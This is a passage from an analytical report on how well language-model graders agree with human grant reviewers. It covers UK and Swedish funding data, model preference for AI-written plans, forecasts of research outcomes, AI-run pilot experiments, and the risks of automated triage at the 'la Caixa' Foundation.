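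Choosing reviewers differently may not improve agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They looked at reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, among other factors, and found that most of the effects on agreement were small.

### Scores for 2,267 UK applications

Thelwall and colleagues made the largest comparison on recent applications, using two ESRC calls and two EPSRC calls from 2023. They tested six models that run offline: four sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The models saw only the vision and approach sections, so they could probably do better with the whole application.

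Gemma 3 27B did best, with a mean rank correlation of 0.26 between the average of its ten scores and the average reviewer score. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which reason at length before answering, did consistently worse, and the smallest Gemma did much worse, although the margins of error were wide. The next table compares Gemma 3 27B with individual reviewers instead of averages.

| Funding call | Two reviewers | Model and one reviewer | Two panellists | Model and one panellist |
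|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC 2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model came close to matching a reviewer in the first ESRC call, where reviewers agreed least. In the second EPSRC call, reviewers agreed much more with each other but only slightly more with the model. The EPSRC reviewers may have shared some judgment that the model couldn't make from two sections of text, but four calls are too few to tell.

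The comparison with panellists, where the gap looks much larger, is unfair to the model. Panellists receive the reviewers' scores and comments before they give their own first scores. Two panellists who copied the reviewers' average would agree perfectly without reading the proposal, so the 0.38 doesn't measure how well independent experts agree. Panellists also score many proposals each, which may lead them to use the scale more consistently. They score only the shortlist, which leaves out the weakest proposals and makes ranking harder for everyone, including the model.

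### What one more reviewer would have achieved

The model's correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score is slightly higher than the 0.24 between two reviewers, which might suggest that the model is as good as a reviewer. But another human would also correlate better with an average than with a single score. The expected correlation with the average of k reviewers is approximately

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × R))

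where R is the correlation between two reviewers and r is the newcomer's correlation with a single reviewer. For an additional human reviewer, r equals R. With three reviewers and R = 0.242, this gives

0.242 × √(3 / 1.484) = 0.34

The model's correlation of 0.26 is therefore lower than one more human reviewer would have achieved. Putting the model's correlation with single reviewers (0.186) into the formula gives 0.26, the observed figure. The formula is an approximation, because it assumes interchangeable reviewers and ordinary rather than rank correlations, and the number of reviewers per application varied.

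The same approach can estimate how much the model would add to a set of reviews. Suppose that each reviewer's score combines an opinion that reviewers in the field share with errors of the reviewer's own, and that the model's errors are unrelated to theirs. If everyone's scores have the same spread and count equally, the average score would follow the shared opinion this closely:

| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with the shared opinion |
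|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the model | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the model | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, the model is worth about half a reviewer. Adding it to three reviewers helps a little, but replacing the third reviewer with it makes the average slightly worse. The University of Sheffield project *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists simulating the use of model scores in grant review among the aims on its page.

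The table also shows that any grader's agreement with reviewers like these is limited. Even a grader that perfectly reproduced their shared opinion would have a correlation of only 0.70 with the average of three reviewers.

### Swedish fellowships from 1994

Sandström and Thelwall found similar results for 142 medical fellowship applications from a different country and decade. The Swedish reviewers scored the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4. The table gives the correlations between each model's scores and the reviewers' scores, taken from a later summary by Thelwall and colleagues.

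| Model | Title and summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Magistral Small | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.21 | Too few valid scores |

Four of the five models with results for both kinds of input did better with the summary. However, a correlation based on 142 proposals has a standard error of about 0.08, and every model scored the same proposals, so an unusual sample could have affected them all. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither kind of input was clearly better.

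If the advantage is real, it has several possible explanations, none of which the study tested. The models may have based their scores mainly on the topic and type of method, which the summary already gives. A longer text would then mostly add distractions. The models agreed with each other more when they saw only summaries, which fits this explanation. Length itself may also have hurt the grading, as it seems to have done in the planted-flaw experiment. Longer texts would also have contained more of any scanning or translation errors that survived the hand corrections.

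The human benchmark was higher than in the UK study. Two panels scored the same proposal in 26 cases, and their scores correlated at 0.62, nearly twice the best model's correlation. But with so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81, and individual reviewers probably agree less than panels do. Human reviewers in a small national field may also have known things about the applicants that weren't in the text.

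### Stronger agreement at a neutron source

Ding and colleagues report much stronger agreement when Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked applications to use three instruments at the neutron source in Tennessee by comparing them in pairs. The correlations with the human rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and were typically around 0.6. Much of that range could be chance. If the true correlation were 0.6, a round of 30 proposals would often give a correlation anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.8.

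Part of the agreement comes from how the study handled ties. When reviewers gave several proposals the same score, Ding and colleagues ordered those proposals by the model's ranking. They also used the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking. Suppose reviewers gave 30 proposals only three different scores, with ten proposals on each. Under this rule, a grader that ranked the proposals at random would have an average correlation of about 0.3 with the reviewers. Real scores were probably less coarse, so the effect would be smaller, but giving tied proposals the same rank is fairer.

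The study also reports that the correlation rises to at least 0.5 in every round after removing the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements. Removing those proposals is bound to raise the correlation. In the five-proposal example at the start of this report, dropping proposal C, which the reviewers ranked third and the grader fifth, would raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 without improving the grader. Ding and colleagues suggest that the review committee investigate these outliers, which is a better use of them.

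Some of the stronger agreement is probably real. The proposals were short, followed one format and asked for time on the same instrument, and Gemini had the full text of each one. Gemini is also a larger commercial model than the ones in the UK study. But the study doesn't report how closely the facility's own reviewers agreed with each other, so it can't show whether a typical correlation of 0.6 is higher or lower than another reviewer's would have been.

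### Why machine-written proposals may be easier to rank

*IdeaScientist* also found much higher correlations than the UK study. Scores from its best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other. The machine-written proposals came from nine systems.

The systems' output seems to have varied a lot. When all nine used the same underlying model, their average scores on the study's automatic novelty measure ranged from 33 to 69 out of 100. Proposals that differ this much are easier to rank, because a reviewer who is often wrong by one point will still place a proposal that deserves a 2 below one that deserves a 5.

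A calculation shows how much this could matter. Take the UK reviewers, with their correlation of 0.24, and give them proposals whose true quality varies twice as widely. If their errors stay the same size, their correlation rises to

4 × 0.242 / (4 × 0.242 + 0.758) = 0.56

which is what the two experts in *IdeaScientist* achieved. (Doubling the spread multiplies the variance by four, and 0.758 is the share of the original variance due to error.) Gemma 3 27B, with its errors also unchanged, would correlate at about 0.54 with the average of two such reviewers. So the difference between the two studies doesn't have to mean that either the experts or the models in the later one were better. The real spread of quality is unknown in both studies, and better models or a clearer rubric may also have helped. But a funder shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.55 on its own applications because a grader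 reached that level on machine-written ones.

Reviewers seem to agree more easily on weak proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to real scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81% to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the best ones. Part of this difference comes from the threshold, since a small difference in scores can put two reviewers on opposite sides of it when an application scores close to it. In points, the reviewers differed more over the poorer applications.

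Results from two years earlier, obtained with older models, were much less favourable to model judges. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared model judges with experts who had reviewed research ideas about language processing. The best judge agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The experts agreed with each other only 56.1% of the time, so there was little agreement for any judge to match.

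### Comparing the comments

Applicants and panels use the comments as well as the score, and two reviews can give the same score for different reasons. Thorne and colleagues therefore compared comments on two of their six EPSRC proposals, one funded and one unfunded, each with four expert reviews. They had GPT-OSS-20B review both proposals using the three designs from the planted-flaw experiment. A larger model then split all the reviews into separate claims, and software matched claims about the same topic. Experienced EPSRC reviewers judged 500 of the claims, 302 from experts and 198 from models, on whether each was valid, whether they agreed with it, and how much it should affect the score.

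| Source of the claims | Negative claims | Claims with no match | Contradictions | Correlation between positive tone and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17% | 82% | 2.2% | 0.26 |
| Model, one pass | 42% | 87% | 0.4% | 0.43 |
| Model, section by section | 48% | 77% | 2.8% | 0.61 |
| Model, council of personas | 22% | 78% | 2.1% | 0.73 |

Model and expert reviews rarely contradicted each other, mostly because they covered different points. About four in five claims had no counterpart in the other group's reviews. Of the model claims that had one, roughly 3% to 12% contradicted it, depending on the design.

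If a model's claim matches nothing in the expert reviews, the experts didn't necessarily miss it. Experts often say nothing about a requirement that they think the applicant has met, and may list only the weaknesses that decide the outcome. The models and experts differed most clearly on ethics. The models' reviews included specific points about data governance, privacy law and environmental sustainability, while the experts usually only confirmed that the arrangements were adequate. For the basalt proposal, a model's review might include a question about how the team will store the farmer's personal data, while a soil scientist might ask whether monthly visits will miss the burst of gas that follows heavy rain. Both comments could be valid, but the soil scientist's is more relevant to whether the experiment will work.

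The last column shows that experts agreed more readily with praise than with criticism. The difference was small for claims by other experts and much larger for claims by models, especially those from the section-by-section and council designs. Section-by-section review also caught the most planted flaws and produced the largest share of negative claims, which fits the earlier suspicion that it caught more flaws partly because it was harsher.

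An expert who rejects a criticism may also be wrong. The judges saw only one section at a time, to protect the applicants' ideas, so they couldn't check whether a complaint about the budget made sense given the work plan. They also worked at the same university as the applicants. The study covered only two proposals and one small model, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for when comparing comments than as evidence of how a current model would do.

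A funder that runs its own comparison should have experts judge the human and machine comments together, without telling them which are which. It should also record how many of each grader's criticisms the experts accept. A grader that makes 20 criticisms, of which experts accept five, may be less useful to a panel than one that makes six, of which they accept four, because someone has to read them all.

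### Why agreement isn't accuracy

A grader can agree with reviewers because it has the same biases, and this can make the worse of two graders look better. Suppose that reviewers' scores depend on merit, a shared preference for well-known universities, and random error. Merit and the preference are unrelated, have equal influence, and together account for 24% of the variation in scores, so the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.24. One grader responds only to merit, while the other also favors well-known universities. In both graders' scores, random error causes as much variation as merit does.

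| Grader | Correlation with a reviewer | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to merit | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Shares the preference | 0.40 | 0.58 |

A funder that chose the grader that agreed most with reviewers would pick the one that judges merit less accurately. Real funders can't get the figures in the last column, so they wouldn't notice the mistake.

The human scores for the Swedish applications were biased against women. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the same applications in a well-known 1997 study, which, as Sandström and Thelwall recount, found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. The models were given the proposals with personal information removed, so they had little chance to apply the same bias directly. That probably made their scores fairer, but it would also have lowered their correlation with the reviewers'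 scores.

Language models can also share biases that human reviewers don't have. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested this in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, using 32 one-page research plans for eight projects. For each project, a researcher wrote one plan and chatbots available in mid-2025 wrote three, all from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two recent models then scored the plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

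| Scored by | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The models and the human reviewers gave the human-written plans about the same average score, but the models rated the AI-written plans almost a point higher than the human reviewers did. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, either model would score a random human-written plan higher than a random AI-written one only about one time in ten, while the human reviewers would do so about half the time.

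The human reviewers may be the ones in error, having given too little credit for the distinct phases, precise lists of tools and plans for handling risk that the rubric rewards and chatbots readily supply. There were also only eight human-written plans, and some were unusually thin. But the gap was largest for clarity and structure and smallest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal, as one would expect if the models were responding to style. This also fits the evidence in the previous section that models tend to prefer machine-written text. Both models scored ChatGPT's plans highest, so they weren't simply favouring text from their own company.

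A second model is therefore a poor check on the first. A funder that compared Claude's scores with ChatGPT's would have found close agreement and no sign of the gap. In the Swedish study, too, models agreed more with each other than with reviewers, with average correlations of 0.34 and 0.22. *IdeaScientist* couldn't have detected a general preference for machine-written proposals, because it included no human-written ones.

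### Running the comparison on a funder's own applications

The funder should keep each reviewer's score separately, because an average hides how much the reviewers disagreed. It should use only the scores reviewers gave before seeing anyone else's, and leave out reviewers the applicants suggested. It can then calculate the correlation between pairs of reviewers, the correlation between the grader and single reviewers, and the correlation expected for one more reviewer.

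The comparison needs many proposals. A weak correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.16 with 150 proposals and ±0.08 with 600. Gemma 3 27B reached a correlation of 0.26, and another reviewer would be expected to reach 0.34. A funder with one call of 150 applications couldn't reliably detect that difference of 0.08. Combining several calls would give a clearer answer, provided the funder ranks the proposals within each call. Otherwise, a call with weaker applications could raise the correlation just by widening the range of quality.

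The funder should also examine the proposals the grader and the reviewers disagree on most. Suppose the reviewers ranked the basalt proposal 5th out of 40 and the grader ranked it 31st, partly because of the timetable clash between sampling and analysis. The funder could send the proposal to a soil scientist who hasn't seen either result and ask her to list its main weaknesses. If she also finds the clash, the reviewers probably missed it. If she finds nothing serious, the grader was probably too harsh. Repeating this for 20 such proposals would show which side tends to be right when they disagree, which a correlation can't show.

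## Whether high grades predict good research

When a grader and a panel disagree about a proposal, the results of the research could show which was right. The results could also show that both were wrong in cases where they agreed.

Outcomes are an imperfect standard, partly because they depend on luck. Citations measure attention as well as quality, so an average paper in a crowded field may get more citations than an excellent paper in a small one. Rejected proposals also leave no results to compare, which can hide a real relation between grades and outcomes.

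### What a funder can't see

Suppose a grader ranks ten proposals and all ten teams then do the research. These ranks are invented.

| Rank by grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by result | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The rank correlation between grades and results is 0.78, so the grades are a good guide. But if the funder pays for only the four projects with the highest grades, it sees only their results, which rank 4th, 1st, 5th and 2nd overall. The correlation among those four is 0, so the funder would conclude that the grades were useless, even though they had kept out the five worst projects.

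The same thing happens to a lesser degree with larger numbers. If grades and results follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.4 across all proposals, the correlation among the top-graded fifth is only about 0.2.

Testing a new grader on old applications adds another distortion, because a panel chose which ones to fund. If the panel funded a proposal that the grader rates poorly, it probably saw a strength that the grade doesn't reflect, such as the applicant's record. The low-graded projects in the sample are therefore unusually good in other ways, which further weakens the correlation between grades and results and could reverse it. A funder could avoid both problems by funding a few proposals at random and tracking their results.

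### Review scores and later output

The best evidence on human scores comes from the National Institutes of Health. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tracked the publications, citations and patents from more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Better scores were still associated with better outcomes after the study controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage.

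Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles and found that, within that range, the scores did little to distinguish productive grants from unproductive ones. *Research Funding*, an article that argues for awarding some grants by lottery, describes the scores' predictive power in this range as barely better than chance. It also cites two smaller studies, of more than 400 and 1,492 grants, with similar results.

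Both analyses can be right. Leaving out the grants with worse scores narrows the range of scores, as in the example of ten proposals. An average difference can also be real but too small to help anyone choose between grants. Suppose citations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a grant one standard deviation above the median gets 2.7 times as many citations as the median grant. A 15% fall would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.16, and the better-scored of two random grants would get more citations only about 55% of the time.

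The reanalysis is more relevant to a funder that can fund only the best fifth of its applications. But neither analysis shows how well panels screen out weak proposals, because the data include only funded grants.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided the selection problem by having researchers carry out ideas regardless of their scores. The ideas were about prompting language models. Experts had written 19, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Other experts had already rated all of them in the group's 2024 study.

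Each of the 43 researchers chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, without being told whether a person or a machine had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, with scores from 1 to 10.

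| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every criterion, but ended up scoring lower on all of them. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, their lower final scores could be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects.

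Overall scores before and after were almost unrelated within each group, with a rank correlation of 0.12 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. For excitement among the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.39. The margins of error are at least ±0.4, so these figures don't rule out a moderate positive relation, but they aren't evidence of one.

The reviews suggest why the scores changed. Reviewers who saw only the idea often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the project would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished work could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and weak measurements that the first group had mostly overlooked.

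Some plans also promised too much. One AI idea impressed reviewers with its plan to have native speakers rate the output. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made this substitution in six AI ideas and no human ones, though leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions. Another AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist.

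A grade based on a proposal alone therefore assumes that the method will work and that the team can do everything it promises. A grader can check part of what the team promises by confirming that the datasets exist and that the budget covers the human raters, but it can't determine from the text whether the method will work. A grader that exactly reproduced the first reviewers' scores would have recommended the AI ideas, which turned out to be no better than the human ones and may have been worse.

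Results may differ in other fields, and ideas from the much stronger models of late 2026 may hold up better. The final scores were still opinions, although the effectiveness score was tied to measured results.

### Predicting which idea will work better

A funder could ask a model to predict a result that an experiment can check, instead of asking whether an idea is good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers and the test results showing which method worked better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training.

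Twenty-five experts judged 45 difficult pairs about language processing, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right for 29 (64.4%). The difference of seven pairs could be luck, but the experts did no better than chance on their own topics.

To keep the model from remembering the results, Wen and colleagues made sure at least one method in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and restricted the search to earlier papers. They also checked 289 superficial features, such as how specialised a method sounded. Accuracy averaged 81% when a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't, so the model may have relied slightly on such clues.

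Their strictest check used 33 pairs from unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for Si's group. The model got 21 right (63.6%). But each pair compared a new idea with an established method, so if one of the two usually won, always picking it might have scored as well.

Interpreting such percentages requires knowing how the study scored answers. Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it chose the winner both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that made the same choice in both orders, but was no better than chance at picking winners, would score 50%.

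Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same rule in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. After they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, it chose correctly for 77.1% of language-processing pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The test ideas dated from the same years as the training ideas, so both models could have been trained on text about many of them. On pairs from other fields with results from 2024 or later, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 46%. The field and the date changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. One version learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

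Running new experiments is the surest way to rule out that models are remembering the results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual changes in score. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 76% and 38%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea Opus rates highest from a long list would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

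This is much better than the older models managed, but the task was easier than grading proposals. The models could read the finished code, and half of the changes were meant to lower the score, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, even Opus typically predicted only 1.2. This would be a serious problem for a funder looking for breakthroughs.

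Records of earlier experiments can greatly improve predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how well Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of changes to how AI models are trained and run. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. In one setting, asking for the most reasoning instead of the least raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89. A funder that has kept the results of past projects, including the failures, could supply them to the model. For the basalt proposal, it could supply the results of earlier trials of crushed rock.

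### Predicting laboratory results

Results in the natural sciences seem harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned recent physics, chemistry and biology papers into 405 questions about what an experiment would find. They used only papers published after March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data, and blocked web searches. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human specialists about 20%.

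The specialists were much better at judging when their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy was about 5% on results they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% on results they thought were highly predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% however predictable they said the result was. These were older models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but a funder should still test whether a newer grader is more accurate when it is more confident.

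Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models as agents with eight hours, web access and scientific software. The agents ranked experimental conditions by predicted result, such as additives by the yield each would produce in a chemical reaction. On 100 tasks from published studies, the best agent's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with the measured results. This score may understate what such agents can do, because the tasks were chosen partly for their difficulty for GPT-6 Astra. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, whose results no agent could have looked up, 12 of the 13 agents did better than chance.

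The agents' rankings correlated at 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Like the graders in earlier tests, the agents shared many of their mistakes. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one, but its results were no better.

Even with perfect forecasts of experimental results, a funder wouldn't know which experiments to fund. If every soil scientist correctly expects basalt to lower emissions, a trial that confirms it may teach them little. An experiment whose result nobody can predict may be worth more, whichever way it turns out.

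### Running a pilot instead of grading the text

When proposed research can be done entirely on a computer, a funder could have AI agents try a small version of it. This approach most clearly suits machine learning, and could extend to simulations and new analyses of existing data.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) directly compared pilots with judgments based on reading. A research agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each. At each step it produced 15 candidate programs but had time to run only one in full.

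| How the agent chose the candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the plans and code | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilots | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate in full, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Reading achieved about 42% of the possible gain and pilots achieved about 70%, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. The reader and the agent were the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-27B, so a stronger reader might narrow the gap.

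A pilot can fail because of bad programming rather than a bad idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had models write and run the code for ideas about training language models. In one of their two settings, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Newer models may be more dependable. Bansal and colleagues had two of them carry out the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58.

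Pilots also favour ideas that show results quickly. When Si's group trained a model in a 2026 study to propose ideas that did well in automatic runs, the model converged on a few simple ones. Its average result improved, but its best result didn't. A small pilot can also mislead if the full project differs from it in some important way. In one setting that Wang and colleagues studied, the standard program already used a certain training method, and a variant of that method made results worse, although similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere.

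Pilot experiments designed by a model are now cheap enough for funders to consider. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight AI research problems, with a separate AI agent writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the best experts with less than half the computing time. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so pilots of that size for 20 shortlisted proposals would cost about $5,600. But the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs before they trusted a small improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A funder should therefore require repeat runs.

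In all of these studies, the agents tested ideas for solving problems that the researchers had set, with a score to aim for. Few grant applications come with such a score, and agents seem to do worse without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became at most about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

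Agents can't speed up two years of gas measurements on a pasture. In chemistry and biology, they can run simulations, but Tu and colleagues found that in the less successful attempts, agents often calculated something that didn't determine the measured result. For the basalt proposal, an agent could take published measurements of how much emissions vary between plots, simulate the trial a thousand times, and report how often 12 plots would be enough to detect a 20% fall in emissions. This would test whether the design is adequate, but not whether basalt reduces emissions.

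## Deciding what the grade may be used for

A wrong grade does little harm if someone notices it in time. The accuracy a grader needs therefore depends on what the funder does with the grade and who reads the proposal afterwards.

### Six uses, from draft feedback to automatic rejection

| Use | Error that matters most | Who can correct it | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback on a draft | A high grade that hides a serious flaw | The applicant or a colleague | Planted flaws in a few old drafts |
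| Routine checks, such as missing attachments | Calling a complete proposal incomplete | Staff, by opening the file | Comparison with hand checks of past files |
| List of questions for human reviewers | A missed flaw that reviewers then don't look for | A reviewer who reads the whole proposal | Share of the objections that experts accept |
| One score among several | A bias that affects every proposal in the round | The panel, if it sees the score separately | Agreement with single reviewers, the polish test and subgroup checks |
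| Triage with human confirmation | A good proposal that the human checkers also dismiss | The checkers, or someone who hears appeals | A trial in which every proposal also gets a full review |
| Rejection by the model alone | A good proposal that nobody reads | Nobody, unless the applicant can appeal | All of the above, and proof that almost no fundable proposal falls below the cut |

Feedback, routine checks and lists of questions leave every decision with a person. If a grader flags that the soil chemist's sampling ends in the month her analysis should finish, she can check this against her timetable. Omissions are a bigger risk, since a reviewer who receives a list of eight objections may not look for others. A funder can reduce that risk by sending the list only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.

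A score that counts towards the ranking needs stronger evidence. A harsh human reviewer affects only the few proposals they read, but a model that marks down cautious wording does so in every proposal it grades. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that model scores could replace one human reviewer or serve as a cross-check for bias, but they consider the agreement too weak for models to replace experts on the final panel. Since their best model was worth roughly half a reviewer, it makes most sense as a replacement when the funder can't find another person.

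With triage, a proposal can fail without a full review. The funder may lose a whole project if a strong proposal is rejected, whereas passing a weak one wastes only a few hours of reviewers' time. Rejection can also harm the applicant beyond that round. In the Dutch study that Trattner and LaRosa cite, applicants who narrowly missed out later received less funding, partly because they were less likely to apply again.

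### How many good proposals triage would lose

Suppose a funder receives 500 proposals and uses a grader whose scores correlate at 0.26 with the average reviewer score, as Gemma 3 27B's did on UKRI applications. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal in the reviewers' top fifth is 1.40 standard deviations above their average. The grader will score such proposals only slightly above its own average:

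expected grade = 0.26 × 1.40 = 0.364 standard deviations above average

spread around that grade = √(1 − 0.26²) = 0.966

If the funder rejects the lowest-graded half, the cut is at the average. If it rejects the lowest tenth, the cut is 1.282 standard deviations below. Writing Φ for the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point,

chance of falling in the lowest half = Φ((0 − 0.364) / 0.966) = Φ(−0.377) = 35%

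chance of falling in the lowest tenth = Φ((−1.282 − 0.364) / 0.966) = Φ(−1.704) = 4.4%

The losses are 35% and 4.5% when averaged over the whole top fifth of proposals instead of calculated for one typical proposal. The table compares these losses with those from random rejection and from a grader that agrees much more closely with reviewers.

| Proposals rejected | Top-fifth proposals lost at random | Lost with a correlation of 0.26 | Lost with a correlation of 0.6 |
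|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Lowest fifth | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| Lowest half | 50% | 35% | 16% |

Rejecting the lowest-graded half of the proposals would lose about 35 of the 100 in the reviewers' top fifth, compared with 50 if half were rejected at random. Rejecting only the lowest-graded tenth would lose four or five, compared with ten at random. About one in 11 of the 50 proposals rejected in that case would be strong, which gives an idea of how carefully a person checking the rejections would have to read.

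The reviewers' scores are noisy, so their top fifth isn't exactly the best fifth. The earlier estimate was that an average of three UK reviewers correlates at 0.70 with the opinion reviewers share. If so, the grader would correlate with that opinion at about 0.26/0.70, or 0.37. It would lose 29% of the top fifth according to the shared opinion by rejecting half of the proposals, and 3% by rejecting a tenth. Noise in the reviews therefore makes the grader look somewhat worse than it is. But three reviewers would still do better than the grader, putting only about 10% of the same top fifth in their lowest half.

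The calculation assumes the grader is equally informative across the whole range. A real grader might be better or worse at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking decent ones. A funder can find out by tallying the grader's results on its own past applications. Even if the grader reliably spots hopeless proposals, people still have to make the hardest decisions. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in a competitive call often fall in the middle of the distribution.

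### The "la Caixa" Foundation: models flag and people confirm

The "la Caixa" Foundation's programme for health research in Spain and Portugal receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the programme's triage system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. Several of them helped to run or build it. The system uses three small language models and no rubric. The models were trained on the texts and review scores of the programme's earlier proposals, and each sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then look over the flagged proposal, and it goes to full review if either has a reasonable doubt.

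The foundation first ran the system in 2022 alongside its normal process, so every proposal still got a full review. It has used the system in its actual selection process since 2023. The 2025 figures come from “la Caixa” Foundation's *Results of the Call* and Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which is an extract from a news story in Nature.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by the models | Rescued by the checkers | Removed |
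|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

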